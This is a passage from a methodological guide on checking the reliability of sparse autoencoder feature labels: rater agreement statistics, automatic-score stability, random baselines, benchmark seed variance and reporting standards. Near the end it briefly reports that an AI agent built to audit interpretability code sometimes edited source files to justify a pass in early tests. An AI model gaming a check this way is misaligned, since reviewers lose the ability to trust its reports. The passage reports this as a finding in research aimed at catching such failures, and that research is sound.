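Kissane and colleagues also excluded dead features, which they defined as those not active at least once in 100,000 inputs. That is reasonable, since nobody can label a feature without examples, but it means the percentage they report describes only live features. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, for example, only about 35% of the features were live, so interpreting all of them would still have left most of the dictionary uninterpreted.

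### How the text can change the meaning

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), published before SAEs became popular, showed that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the text researchers use. BERT is an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated its neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag.

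Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether the set contained a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences chosen at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random direction | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
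| Random sentences | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The neurons look meaningful when compared with random sentences, but no more meaningful than random directions in the space. A study that used only the random-sentence control would have missed the second result.

On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. That average probably comes from fewer than ten neurons, because the counts for the four datasets total only 25 sets of sentences. Still, Bolukbasi and colleagues plausibly explain the result by noting that each dataset occupied its own region of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lay close together. The top sentences from one dataset therefore tended to come from the same neighbourhood and share a topic, whatever the direction.

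Later researchers responded by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and counted how many of those datasets were represented in each set of top examples. Every set included at least two. This check is useful but lenient, because two datasets can contain similar writing.

The label of an SAE feature can depend on which evidence is used. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes features and tested it on Gemma-2-2B. For one feature, the 45 public examples mostly showed the English word "the". When the agent tried every token in the model's vocabulary in isolation, the feature responded to 22 tokens, none of which was in those examples. They included "Nella" and "Nei", Italian words for "in the". Another feature responded to no token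 in isolation, but it responded to 39 tokens when they followed "Despite".

### Who rated which features

Measuring agreement requires at least two people to rate the same feature without seeing each other's answers. Many of the best-known human studies of SAEs weren't designed for this, including *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) and the JumpReLU study *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is a large study of image models. Two studies from late 2026, *From Input to Output* and *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), do report agreement. *DECODE* tested a tool for finding badly explained features.

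| Study | Raters and features | Independent ratings per feature | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAEs | 5 raters, 150 features; 7 raters, 192 features | One | Can't be calculated |
| JumpReLU SAEs | 5 raters, 405 ratings of features from 81 SAEs | Unclear | – |
| Kissane and colleagues | 2 authors, 30 features per SAE | One joint verdict | Can't be calculated |
| Vision transformers | 6,600 annotated features | One final label after cross-checking | Can't be calculated from the final labels |
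| *From Input to Output* | 2 researchers, 40 features | Two | 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the question |
| *DECODE* | 3 experts, 233 features | One for 200, two for 20, three for 13 | 0.48 to 0.66, depending on the pair |

The rating counts in the Gated SAE study show that each feature had only one rater. On Pythia-2.8B, each of the five raters rated one feature from each of two SAE types at 15 places in the model. The total is 5 × 2 × 15 = 150 ratings, which equals the number of features. The same calculation gives the 192 ratings on Gemma-7B, where one of the seven raters rated twice as many features as each of the others.

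This design was reasonable for comparing Gated SAEs with ordinary ones. The raters saw features in random order without knowing which SAE they came from. Each rater judged both types, so a strict rater lowered the scores of both. With No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (p = 0.06), a difference too uncertain to call them more interpretable. But we can't tell from the study whether a second person would have given any particular feature the same rating.

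The JumpReLU study used a similar design, with examples from the whole range of activations, and found similar ratings for JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs. Each SAE received five ratings, but it's unclear from the study's description whether all five were for the same feature.

Kissane and colleagues give 95% intervals for their percentages. For the layer where 60% of features were interpretable, the interval is 40.6% to 77.3%. It accounts for the small sample of features, but not for the chance that other people would have judged them differently.

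The vision study covered 200 features in each layer it annotated. In a separate blind test, the team and 16 people from outside the field rated a mix of SAE features and ordinary neurons. Both groups found the SAE features more interpretable at every layer, so the result doesn't depend on the team's expertise. For the 6,600 annotations, team members refined the descriptions by repeatedly checking each other's work. This probably improved the labels, but the team can't measure agreement from them unless it keeps what each person wrote first.

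In *From Input to Output*, two SAE researchers independently rated the agent's explanations without seeing the agent's own scores. They agreed closely on how plausible the explanations were (weighted kappa 0.84). They agreed less on whether the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes have the same meaning, related meanings or no clear connection (0.58, with the same answer for 28 of 40 features). Both tasks gave the researchers a finished explanation, which makes agreement easier than if each person wrote a label from scratch.

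The *DECODE* experts sorted features into five categories, such as "well explained" and "noisy". They disagreed mainly because some were stricter than others about what counted as well explained. Only 33 features had more than one expert's label. If the kappas come from those features, they are imprecise, because each pair of experts had labeled only about 20 of the same features on average.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

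Two people who both answer "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of features on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each kept their own rate of yes answers but gave them to features at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for less than chance.

Suppose two people rate 100 features:

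| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: yes** | 70 | 14 |
| **Rater 1: no** | 10 | 6 |

The two raters agree on 76 of 100 features. Rater 1 says yes to 84% and rater 2 to 80%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.704. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.19. If yes and no were equally common for both raters, the same 76% agreement would give a kappa of 0.52.

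The low value reflects how poorly the raters agreed on which features to reject. Of the 36 "no" answers they gave between them, only 12 (33%) were for features that both rejected, while 85% of the "yes" answers were for features that both accepted. The ratings support a claim that roughly 80% of features look interpretable, because each rater accepted about that share, but they are almost useless for deciding which features to discard.

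In the BERT study, the annotators agreed on 82% of the sets for random directions, but they never agreed that a set had no pattern. Without any such agreement, kappa can't be above zero. For neurons, they agreed on 92% of the sets, and kappa was about 0.70.

Some researchers correct for chance agreement differently when one answer is much more common. *CAVE* (2025), a study of unusual scenes in photographs, reports Gwet's AC2 alongside other measures because AC2's estimate of chance agreement depends less on how common each answer is. The unweighted version of AC2 gives 0.66 for the example above, while kappa gives 0.19. A team could choose whichever number looks better, so it should pick a measure in advance and publish all four counts.

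Weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *From Input to Output* used quadratic weights, which count a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, and copes with missing ratings and ordered scales. It compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled together and paired at random, Dₑ:

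α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

In the worked example, Dₒ is 0.24 and Dₑ is about 0.297, so alpha is also 0.19.

There is no standard threshold for acceptable agreement. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of automated exam scoring, treats an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8 as acceptable, while Joshi and colleagues set theirs at 0.6.

Kappa is also hard to compare across studies because it depends on which features the researchers choose. *From Input to Output* deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores. Its two researchers agreed on 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, for a kappa of 0.83. If 90% of the features had passed, the same agreement rate would have given a kappa of only 0.58.

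### One feature with two labels, or two features with one

Labels can make two training runs look more different or more alike than they are. Comparing both the labels and the activations on the same text separates the possibilities:

| | Labels mean the same | Labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Activations agree** | The feature and its label replicate | Probably one feature with two labels |
| **Activations differ** | Probably two features with one label | Neither replicates |

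Two people can label the same feature differently without either making a mistake. *From Input to Output* gives the example of a feature that is active on words about cats and makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Someone who looks at the inputs might call it a cat feature, while someone who looks at the outputs might call it a feature for affection. Of the features with reliable descriptions of both inputs and outputs, the study classified 70.7% as having different meanings on the two sides. This figure is rough because it relies on the classification on which the two researchers agreed only moderately, but it is still a good reason to specify whether a label describes inputs or outputs.

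To check whether the same feature gets different labels in different runs, the team can take pairs of features that match across seeds and have a different person label each feature in a pair, without knowing which run it came from. A third person, also blind to the run, then judges whether the two labels mean the same thing. The baseline is how often two people give equivalent labels to a single feature from one run. If that figure is 70% and the labels agree for 68% of the matched pairs, retraining adds almost nothing to the ordinary disagreement between people.

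A second test is to swap the labels. Someone who has seen neither feature uses the first run's label to predict which new inputs will activate the second run's feature, and then does the reverse. If both labels predict both features well, the labels differ only in wording. In a similar task in *C²R* (2026), three annotators wrote explanations for 30 features and each made 450 predictions from them. Researchers can check predictions against the real activations, which they can't do with ratings.

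Two features with the same label may respond to different things, which the team can check by reading the inputs on which only one of them is active. For example, two features labelled "legal citations" might respond to statutes in one run and court cases in the other. Broad labels such as "punctuation" will also coincide by chance, so the team should measure how often unmatched features get equivalent labels.

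Reading features side by side can reveal problems that individual labels don't show. One *DECODE* expert found a feature that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate on its own. In another dictionary, the "sta" feature might also be active on "state" and still get the same label.

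When people have already annotated the data, researchers may be able to skip new labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features of image models to existing annotations, then checked the matches using pairs of synthetic images that differed in exactly one attribute. Using existing annotations avoids disagreements over wording but can only find concepts that someone has already annotated.

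### A labelling protocol

A team that wants its labels to count as evidence could follow these steps:

1. **Draw the features at random.** Sample from the live features, and report how many were dead and how the team defined "dead". Features chosen for a specific claim should form a separate group.
2. **Fix the examples.** Use several kinds of text and take examples from the whole range of activations. *DECODE*, for instance, divided the range into four bands and took five examples from each. Add inputs that seem to fit the likely label but don't activate the feature.
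3. **Mix in controls.** Include random directions and sets of unrelated examples, formatted like the real features. Show some real features twice, to measure how consistent each person is.
4. **Write the rules down.** State whether labels describe inputs or outputs, how specific they should be, and what separates Yes, Maybe and No. Practise on features that won't be in the test.
5. **Keep raters blind.** They shouldn't know the seed, the type of SAE, the hypothesis or anyone else's answers. They also shouldn't see labels written by a language model, whose scores depend heavily on choices in the labelling process, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). One *DECODE* expert read the machine-written explanations before the examples and later had to reverse three labels. The two who read the examples first didn't have this problem.
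6. **Give features at least two raters.** If time is short, do this for a random subset.
7. **Choose the measure and threshold in advance.** Joshi and colleagues did this when seven language models classified the claims in interpretability papers. Agreement on the type of method passed their threshold of 0.6, with an alpha of 0.66. Agreement on the strength of the claim missed it, at 0.56, and they reported both.
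8. **Publish the raw ratings.** Include each rater's first answer, the examples shown and their order, along with an anonymous code for the rater. If raters discuss their disagreements afterwards, the final labels go in a separate column.

The number of features needed in step 6 depends on how common each answer is. If raters agree 85% of the time, a 95% interval of about ±0.15 around kappa requires roughly 90 features when half of them pass and 210 when 80% do. The *DECODE* experts took between half a minute and just over a minute per judgement. At a minute each, two people could rate 210 features in about seven hours of combined work, though writing careful labels would take longer.

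Double rating also leaves less time for covering new features. *DECODE* trained a classifier on each expert's labels to fill in labels for the features that expert hadn't inspected. The team checked the results against reference labels that one author had settled with help from a language model. Combining the three experts' work corrected a net 158 labels by replacing the classifier's predictions with human judgements, but only 9 through majority votes. For a claim about a whole dictionary, it may therefore be better to have two people rate a random subset and one person rate the rest. A claim about a single feature needs several independent labels for that feature and for each of its matches in the new dictionaries.

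## Checking automatic labels and benchmark scores

Researchers can rarely rate every feature in a dictionary by hand, so they usually use language models. One model, the explainer, writes a label for a feature based on texts where it is active. Another, the scorer, uses the label to predict the feature's behaviour on other texts. The autointerpretability score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

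The score comes in several versions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from July 2026, tested four:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active, and the score is the correlation with its real activations (0 is chance).
- Detection: the scorer picks out the texts on which the feature is active, and the score is an AUROC (0.5 is chance).
- Fuzzing: the scorer judges whether marked tokens within a text fit the label, again scored by AUROC.
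- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the label, and the score is high if the feature's strongest activations fall on texts that do.

### Changing one step of the pipeline

The study used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss language model, and aimed for about 250 active features per test. It changed one step at a time:

- the corpus (the Pile, the web-text collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code);
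- the draw, meaning which ten texts the pipeline sampled from the 100 on which the feature was most active (five draws);
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases).

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

To measure reliability, the team used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

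Suppose the scores of different features have a standard deviation of 0.10, and repeated scores of the same feature have one of 0.05. The ICC is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. If both standard deviations are 0.10, it falls to 0.5. The study treats values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. In this table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

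| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and purity scores had essentially no reliability when only the draw changed. An estimated intraclass correlation (ICC) can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one feature differ as much as the scores of different features. One Pythia feature got nearly identical labels in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so checking that the labels agree wouldn't reveal that the scores are unreliable.

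Part of this may be a flaw in the experiment. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. With around 200 features, independent sampling should move the average by only about 0.02. The five averages also rose and fell in the same order on Apertus, a different model. Something shared by all the features in a draw, such as the order of the texts, probably affected the scores. Such a shift lowers the ICC used for draws. But it can't change how the features rank, and the rankings were no more stable.

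A low ICC between corpora is easier to explain, because a feature for Wikipedia-style text may really behave differently on code. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text.

Except for fuzzing, the scores stayed reliable when the labels were reworded, which suggests that the scorer responds to a label's meaning. However, Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them, which could make the results look better than they are. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia instead, detection stayed reliable at 0.87, but purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

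### Stable averages and unstable rankings

On Apertus, the average detection score was between 0.599 and 0.604 in all five draws, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw were no more likely than random features to be among the top ten in another. A stable average therefore doesn't show that the scores of individual features are reliable.

The study measures this with top-k overlap, the number of features that appear in both top-k lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. For two random lists of k features from a pool of N, the expected overlap is about k/(2N − k). The lift is the observed overlap divided by the expected overlap, so a lift of 1 means the lists overlap as much as they would by chance. For detection on Apertus, the lift across draws was 0.99.

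One reason is that the detection score is coarse. The scorer gives a yes-or-no answer for ten texts that activate the feature and ten that don't, so each mistake lowers the score by 0.05. The standard deviation across features was also about 0.05, so two features typically differed by one or two answers out of 20.

A good ICC doesn't guarantee that the ten highest-scoring features will stay the same. When the explainer was changed on Pythia, detection scores had an ICC of 0.75, but the two top-ten lists had a lift of 2.56, which corresponds to one shared feature. A researcher who studies the ten "most interpretable" features could therefore get an almost entirely different set by switching explainers.

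Averaging several draws makes individual scores more reliable, as long as the ICC is above zero. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of m scores is

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC).

The Pythia detection score has an ICC of 0.18, so reaching 0.5 requires averaging five draws, and reaching 0.75 requires 14. For Apertus, with an ICC of 0.07, reaching 0.5 requires 14 draws. Averaging more draws of the same kind probably wouldn't help for simulation.

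### Pipeline choices against SAE type

The team also scored three types of SAE (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU) with the pipeline held fixed, then estimated how much each choice contributed to the variance in scores:

| Source of variance | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% / 39% | 60% / 46% | 48% / 29% | 24% / 23% |
| Draw | 50% / 47% | 20% / 17% | 11% / 8% | 63% / 62% |
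| Explainer | 5% / 5% | 11% / 9% | 11% / 6% | 7% / 9% |
| Wording | 4% / 5% | 8% / 13% | 29% / 57% | 7% / 5% |
| SAE type | 2% / 3% | 1% / 15% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |

Together, the four pipeline choices affected every score more than SAE type did in both models. Some percentages in the paper's main text differ from these but support the same conclusion. Which SAE type looked best also depended on the score used. On Pythia, Matryoshka features scored 0.44 standard deviations below ReLU features on simulation, but the two types were practically equal on fuzzing.

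These percentages make comparisons between papers look risky, since two papers will rarely use the same corpus, draw and explainer. They matter less for comparisons within one paper, where both SAEs go through the same pipeline and an average over many features can be precise even when each feature's score is mostly noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored a fixed Gemma Scope SAE five times with different evaluation seeds, using 1,000 features each time. The average automatic score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across the five runs.

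An average score can still mostly reflect features that contribute little. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out that most evaluations weight all features equally, although a few account for much of the activation. In the SAEs it examined, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The features that contributed most were also less interpretable. A random sample of 1,000 features from a dictionary of 65,536 has about a 14% chance of including any of the top ten. It therefore helps to also report an average weighted by each feature's contribution.

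### A stability check and its thresholds

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a check to run before drawing conclusions from automatic scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, by default the draw. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift of the top-k lists is at least 2. If either test fails, the paper advises against comparing the scores with those in other papers unless both used the same pipeline. None of the four scores would have passed this check across draws, because every ICC was below 0.5. The draw experiment took about 6,000 language-model calls and six hours on Pythia, so most teams can run the check.

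The lift threshold is too lenient for anyone choosing individual features. With a pool of 250 features, two top-ten lists with a lift of 2 share fewer than one feature on average. The number of shared features is easier to judge and should appear next to the lift.

The study also asks every paper that uses automatic scores to report:

- the corpus, with its size and type of text;
- the number of activating examples and how the team chose them;
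- the number of draws, with a single draw listed as a limitation;
- the explainer's name and version;
- at least one measure of stability.

Papers should also report the scorer's name and version, since earlier research found that weaker scorers give lower scores. They should state how many features each choice excludes. For example, requiring ten activating examples instead of one cut the number of usable Apertus features from 264 to 130.

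The study used one scorer and one layer per model, with between 100 and 267 features per condition. It didn't test every combination of choices, so the variance percentages are approximate. It also tested only whether scores are repeatable, not whether they measure the right thing.

### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

A good automatic score shows that a label predicts when a feature is active, but the feature may still reflect nothing the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions, according to Gerasimov and colleagues.

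One likely reason is that even a random network produces different activations for different words. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for the word "lock", and the label "the word lock" will predict the feature's activations well. The label is accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned to do with it.

Some features in the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also got high detection scores. But stability across seeds clearly separated this network from the trained GPT-2.

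In the trained GPT-2, automatic labels did give some information about stability. Perfect detection scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. Among features with good scores, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 features into the two groups from their labels alone. These are averages, so the stability of a particular feature still has to be tested with new seeds.

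Another control keeps the trained language model but randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, random baselines such as SAEs with a frozen random decoder matched fully trained SAEs on automatic labelling, causal editing and sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise a concept from only a few features.

Chanin ran two related controls on a Gemma Scope SAE. One shuffled the decoder vectors among the features, and the other used random weights with the same L0 as the original SAE. RAVEL, in the last column, tests whether changing features can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others.

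| SAE | Automatic labels | Sparse probing with 5 features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Decoder vectors shuffled | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the first two scores because they depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen random decoder can also score well for this reason, because its encoder is still trained. A claim about a feature's direction therefore needs a test that uses the decoder, such as an intervention.

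The last row gives a better null baseline than 0.5 or zero. An automatic score of 0.75, for example, is only slightly more than halfway from the random SAE's score to the trained SAE's.

### When one training method seems to beat another

Papers that propose a new type of SAE usually support it with a small gain on SAEBench. Chanin tested whether such gains would persist after retraining, using four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds, on 300 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, and calculated 34 scores. Many of these are versions of the same benchmark that use different numbers of features.

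For each score, the question was which variant came first under each seed:

| Number of different winners across three seeds | Scores | Expected if winners were random |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 2 |
| Two | 16 | 19 |
| Three | 9 | 13 |

On 25 of the 34 scores, a researcher who trained each variant once could have reported a different winner by using another seed. Nine scores had three different winners, fewer than the roughly 13 expected if winners were random. Another nine always had the same winner, compared with about two expected by chance. These included four measures of the SAE itself, such as reconstruction error and the share of live features.

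Chanin also compared the variance between variants with the variance between seeds and between checkpoints within each run. Only seven scores differed clearly between variants: the same four basic measures, two versions of a sparse-probing test called sae-probes, and one part of RAVEL. For automatic labels, differences between variants accounted for 16% of the variance, which Chanin counts as weak evidence that the variants differed at all.

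The variants were deliberately similar, so this was a hard test. A second group contained four SAEs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka with 50 or 100 active features, each trained once on 1.5 billion tokens. The benchmarks agreed more on how to rank these, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants. The spread between the four SAEs was about five to seven times the noise between saved points on sae-probes, but only 1.8 times the noise for automatic labels. SAEBench is therefore much better at separating quite different SAEs than at choosing between two settings of the same one, although many papers use it to choose between settings.

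Sae-probes may do better partly because it averages over 113 classification tasks, while the default sparse-probing test has five datasets.

A benchmark score can consistently rank the same variant first even when that variant isn't the best. One of the nine consistent scores came from Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which measures whether removing features for one concept leaves similar concepts unaffected. With 500 features removed, the TPP score fell during training, so the variant ranked best was the one whose score had fallen least. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which tests whether removing features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, had similar problems.

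Chanin then tested the benchmarks on artificial data with known features. At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with how well the SAEs had recovered those features (−0.03). SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87. Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR, which seems right on this evidence. The same test couldn't be applied to automatic labelling, because artificial activations have no accompanying text for a labeller to describe.

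### Good scores without reproducible features

Benchmarks mostly measure what a dictionary can do, but two dictionaries can do the same things with different features. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues published a direct comparison of benchmark performance and feature similarity, using four types of SAE on three language models.

Only 2% of the features in a BatchTopK SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B for 5 million tokens strictly matched the 500-million-token reference, but its reconstruction was just modestly worse. Single-feature sparse probing results were also close to the reference, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes did better. Automatic scores followed no consistent trend and in several settings were higher with less data.

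The choice of training activations could also raise automatic scores without improving the dictionary in other ways. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced random sampling with a method that favours activations far from those already selected, automatic scores rose in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse.

A dictionary trained on little data may therefore be perfectly adequate as input to a classifier, even if few of its features are reproducible.

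### Running a fair comparison

To test whether method A produces better SAEs than method B:

1. Choose the main score, the smallest difference that would matter, and the number of seeds before training. Check that the score can tell a trained SAE from a random one.
2. Give both methods the same activations, dictionary size and effort in tuning. Match L0, then repeat the comparison at matched explained variance.
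3. Train at least five seeds per method. Three are enough to reveal a serious problem but give a poor estimate of the spread.
4. Score every SAE with the same corpus, explainer, scorer and number of draws. Score at least one SAE several times, to see how much of the spread comes from the evaluation.
5. Calculate one average per training run. The independent results are the runs, so 1,000 features from one SAE don't count as 1,000 observations.
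6. Report every run's average, the spread between seeds, and the difference between methods with its 95% interval.
7. Report the share of features that match between seeds for each method, next to its null baseline.

For step 6, let s be the typical standard deviation between seeds and S the number of seeds per method. If the spread is similar for both methods, the difference has to exceed

t × s × √(2/S)

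to be significant at the 5% level, where t comes from a t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This is about 2.3s for three seeds and 1.5s for five. (Chanin gives the same formula for repeated evaluations but prints smaller multipliers, 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from it.)

Suppose five seeds give these averages:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
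| **Method A** | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| **Method B** | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Method B's mean score is 0.02 higher than method A's. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.016 for both methods, so the difference would have to exceed 0.023 to be significant. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.003 to 0.043, which includes zero. With the same means and spread over ten seeds, the threshold would fall to 0.015 and the difference would be significant. Method A scored higher on seed 4, so a comparison using only that seed would have favored method A.

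Chanin also publishes the smallest difference that a single evaluation of each SAE can detect, such as 0.016 for automatic labels and 0.008 for sae-probes with five features. Those thresholds come from evaluating one fixed SAE repeatedly, so they leave out the variation between training runs. A gain of 0.02 in the automatic label score could exceed the 0.016 threshold and still disappear when someone retrains both SAEs.

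Testing many scores also makes false positives likely. If two methods were identical, 34 tests at the 5% level would still produce one or two significant differences on average. Researchers should therefore base their conclusion on the score chosen in step 1 and report the other 33 as secondary results.

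## Writing the robustness report and judging someone else's

A robustness appendix can cover many settings and still leave readers unable to tell whether a particular feature would recur. Two papers from early 2026 show how this happens.

### What current papers report

Melander and colleagues use SAEs to break down the effects of neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50. They call each SAE feature a mode, meaning a set of neurons that act together. For four layers, they varied six settings: the L1 penalty, the activation threshold, the dictionary size, the seed, the encoder size, and whether modes could contain negative weights.

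To compare SAEs, they added up all the modes whose activity correlated with each of 1,000 image classes, then correlated each class's sum with the corresponding sum from their baseline SAE. The three seeds gave nearly identical sums. The smallest dictionary was less stable in later layers, and changing the threshold had a moderate effect.

These results don't show whether any single mode recurs. One SAE might have one mode for violins and another three, and the sums could still be the same. Larger dictionaries did have more modes per class, but the sums barely changed. The sums might also agree because each one approximates the neurons' average effect on images of that class, which doesn't depend on the SAE. Correlating the sums with that average would have given a useful baseline.

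The test of the L1 penalty was also weak. These SAEs were sparse because of the threshold, and one of the three penalty values was zero, so changing the penalty was unlikely to matter much. Melander and colleagues conclude that their results are robust if the settings stay away from the extremes. But their baseline threshold, 0.9, was the highest they tried, and reconstruction was worse there than at 0.5.

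The other example is *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's findings from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Ronge et al. had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, with published SAEs of 32,768 features per layer. They varied the feature, layer, language, surrounding words and steering strength (how much they amplified or suppressed a feature).

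The basic findings held up. One feature was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Other features behaved less well:

- A feature with the label "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin".
- Five features in one layer had labels about coffee or coffee drinking. The team chose ten terms to suit each label, but only two of the five responded more strongly to their own list than the other four did.
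- Amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2.
- A feature supposedly about climate change was active on 97% of tokens.

Ronge and colleagues argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern in safety-critical uses. That is a fair reply to anyone who trusts feature labels in general, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are. The steering results are also uncertain. The paper shows one output per strength and sampling was partly random, so another sampling seed might have produced tennis at strength 1. Each layer also had only one dictionary, so the "coff" feature could be an accident of one training run.

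### Three proposals for standards

Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network, and a third later found that both were partly right. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues use this case to argue for reviewing that continues after publication. They propose an online platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms, then turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone can challenge. One sample guideline is to check whether features recur across several SAE training runs. The platform doesn't have a user base yet.

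In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues ask authors to state which behaviour they are explaining, how well the explanation fits, how uncertain it is, which null baselines it beats, and what kind of claim it supports. If several explanations fit equally well, they ask authors to report all of them instead of picking one. They exempt exploratory work.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that runs a project's code and compares the results with its written claims. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. In one project, the code silently evaluated a circuit on only the first 20 examples. Using the full data set changed the key correlation from 0.66 to 0.72. Another project's write-up claimed strong support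 for a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance.

The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they missed. When it couldn't run code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%. The 90% figure isn't a failure rate for published research, because most of the projects were AI-generated, small faults such as a missing package could count, and a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. In early tests, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass.

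| | Lan and colleagues | Méloux and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | The research community | The authors | An AI agent, alongside human reviewers |
| Main question | What problems have others found? | Does the evidence single out this explanation? | Does the code produce the reported results? |
| New SAE seeds | A sample guideline | One way to estimate uncertainty | Not on the checklist |
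| Null baselines | A sample guideline | Expected for every claim | Only a check that effects are large relative to a baseline |

All three proposals call for reporting uncertainty, but none specifies how many seeds a claim about a feature needs. They could work well together, because running the code catches errors that careful statistics would miss, and a project whose code runs may still lack a null baseline.

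Patil and colleagues already combine several of these elements in their study of physics networks. They registered predictions, used a null baseline, trained three SAEs per network, and tried smaller dictionaries and TopK.

### A one-page template

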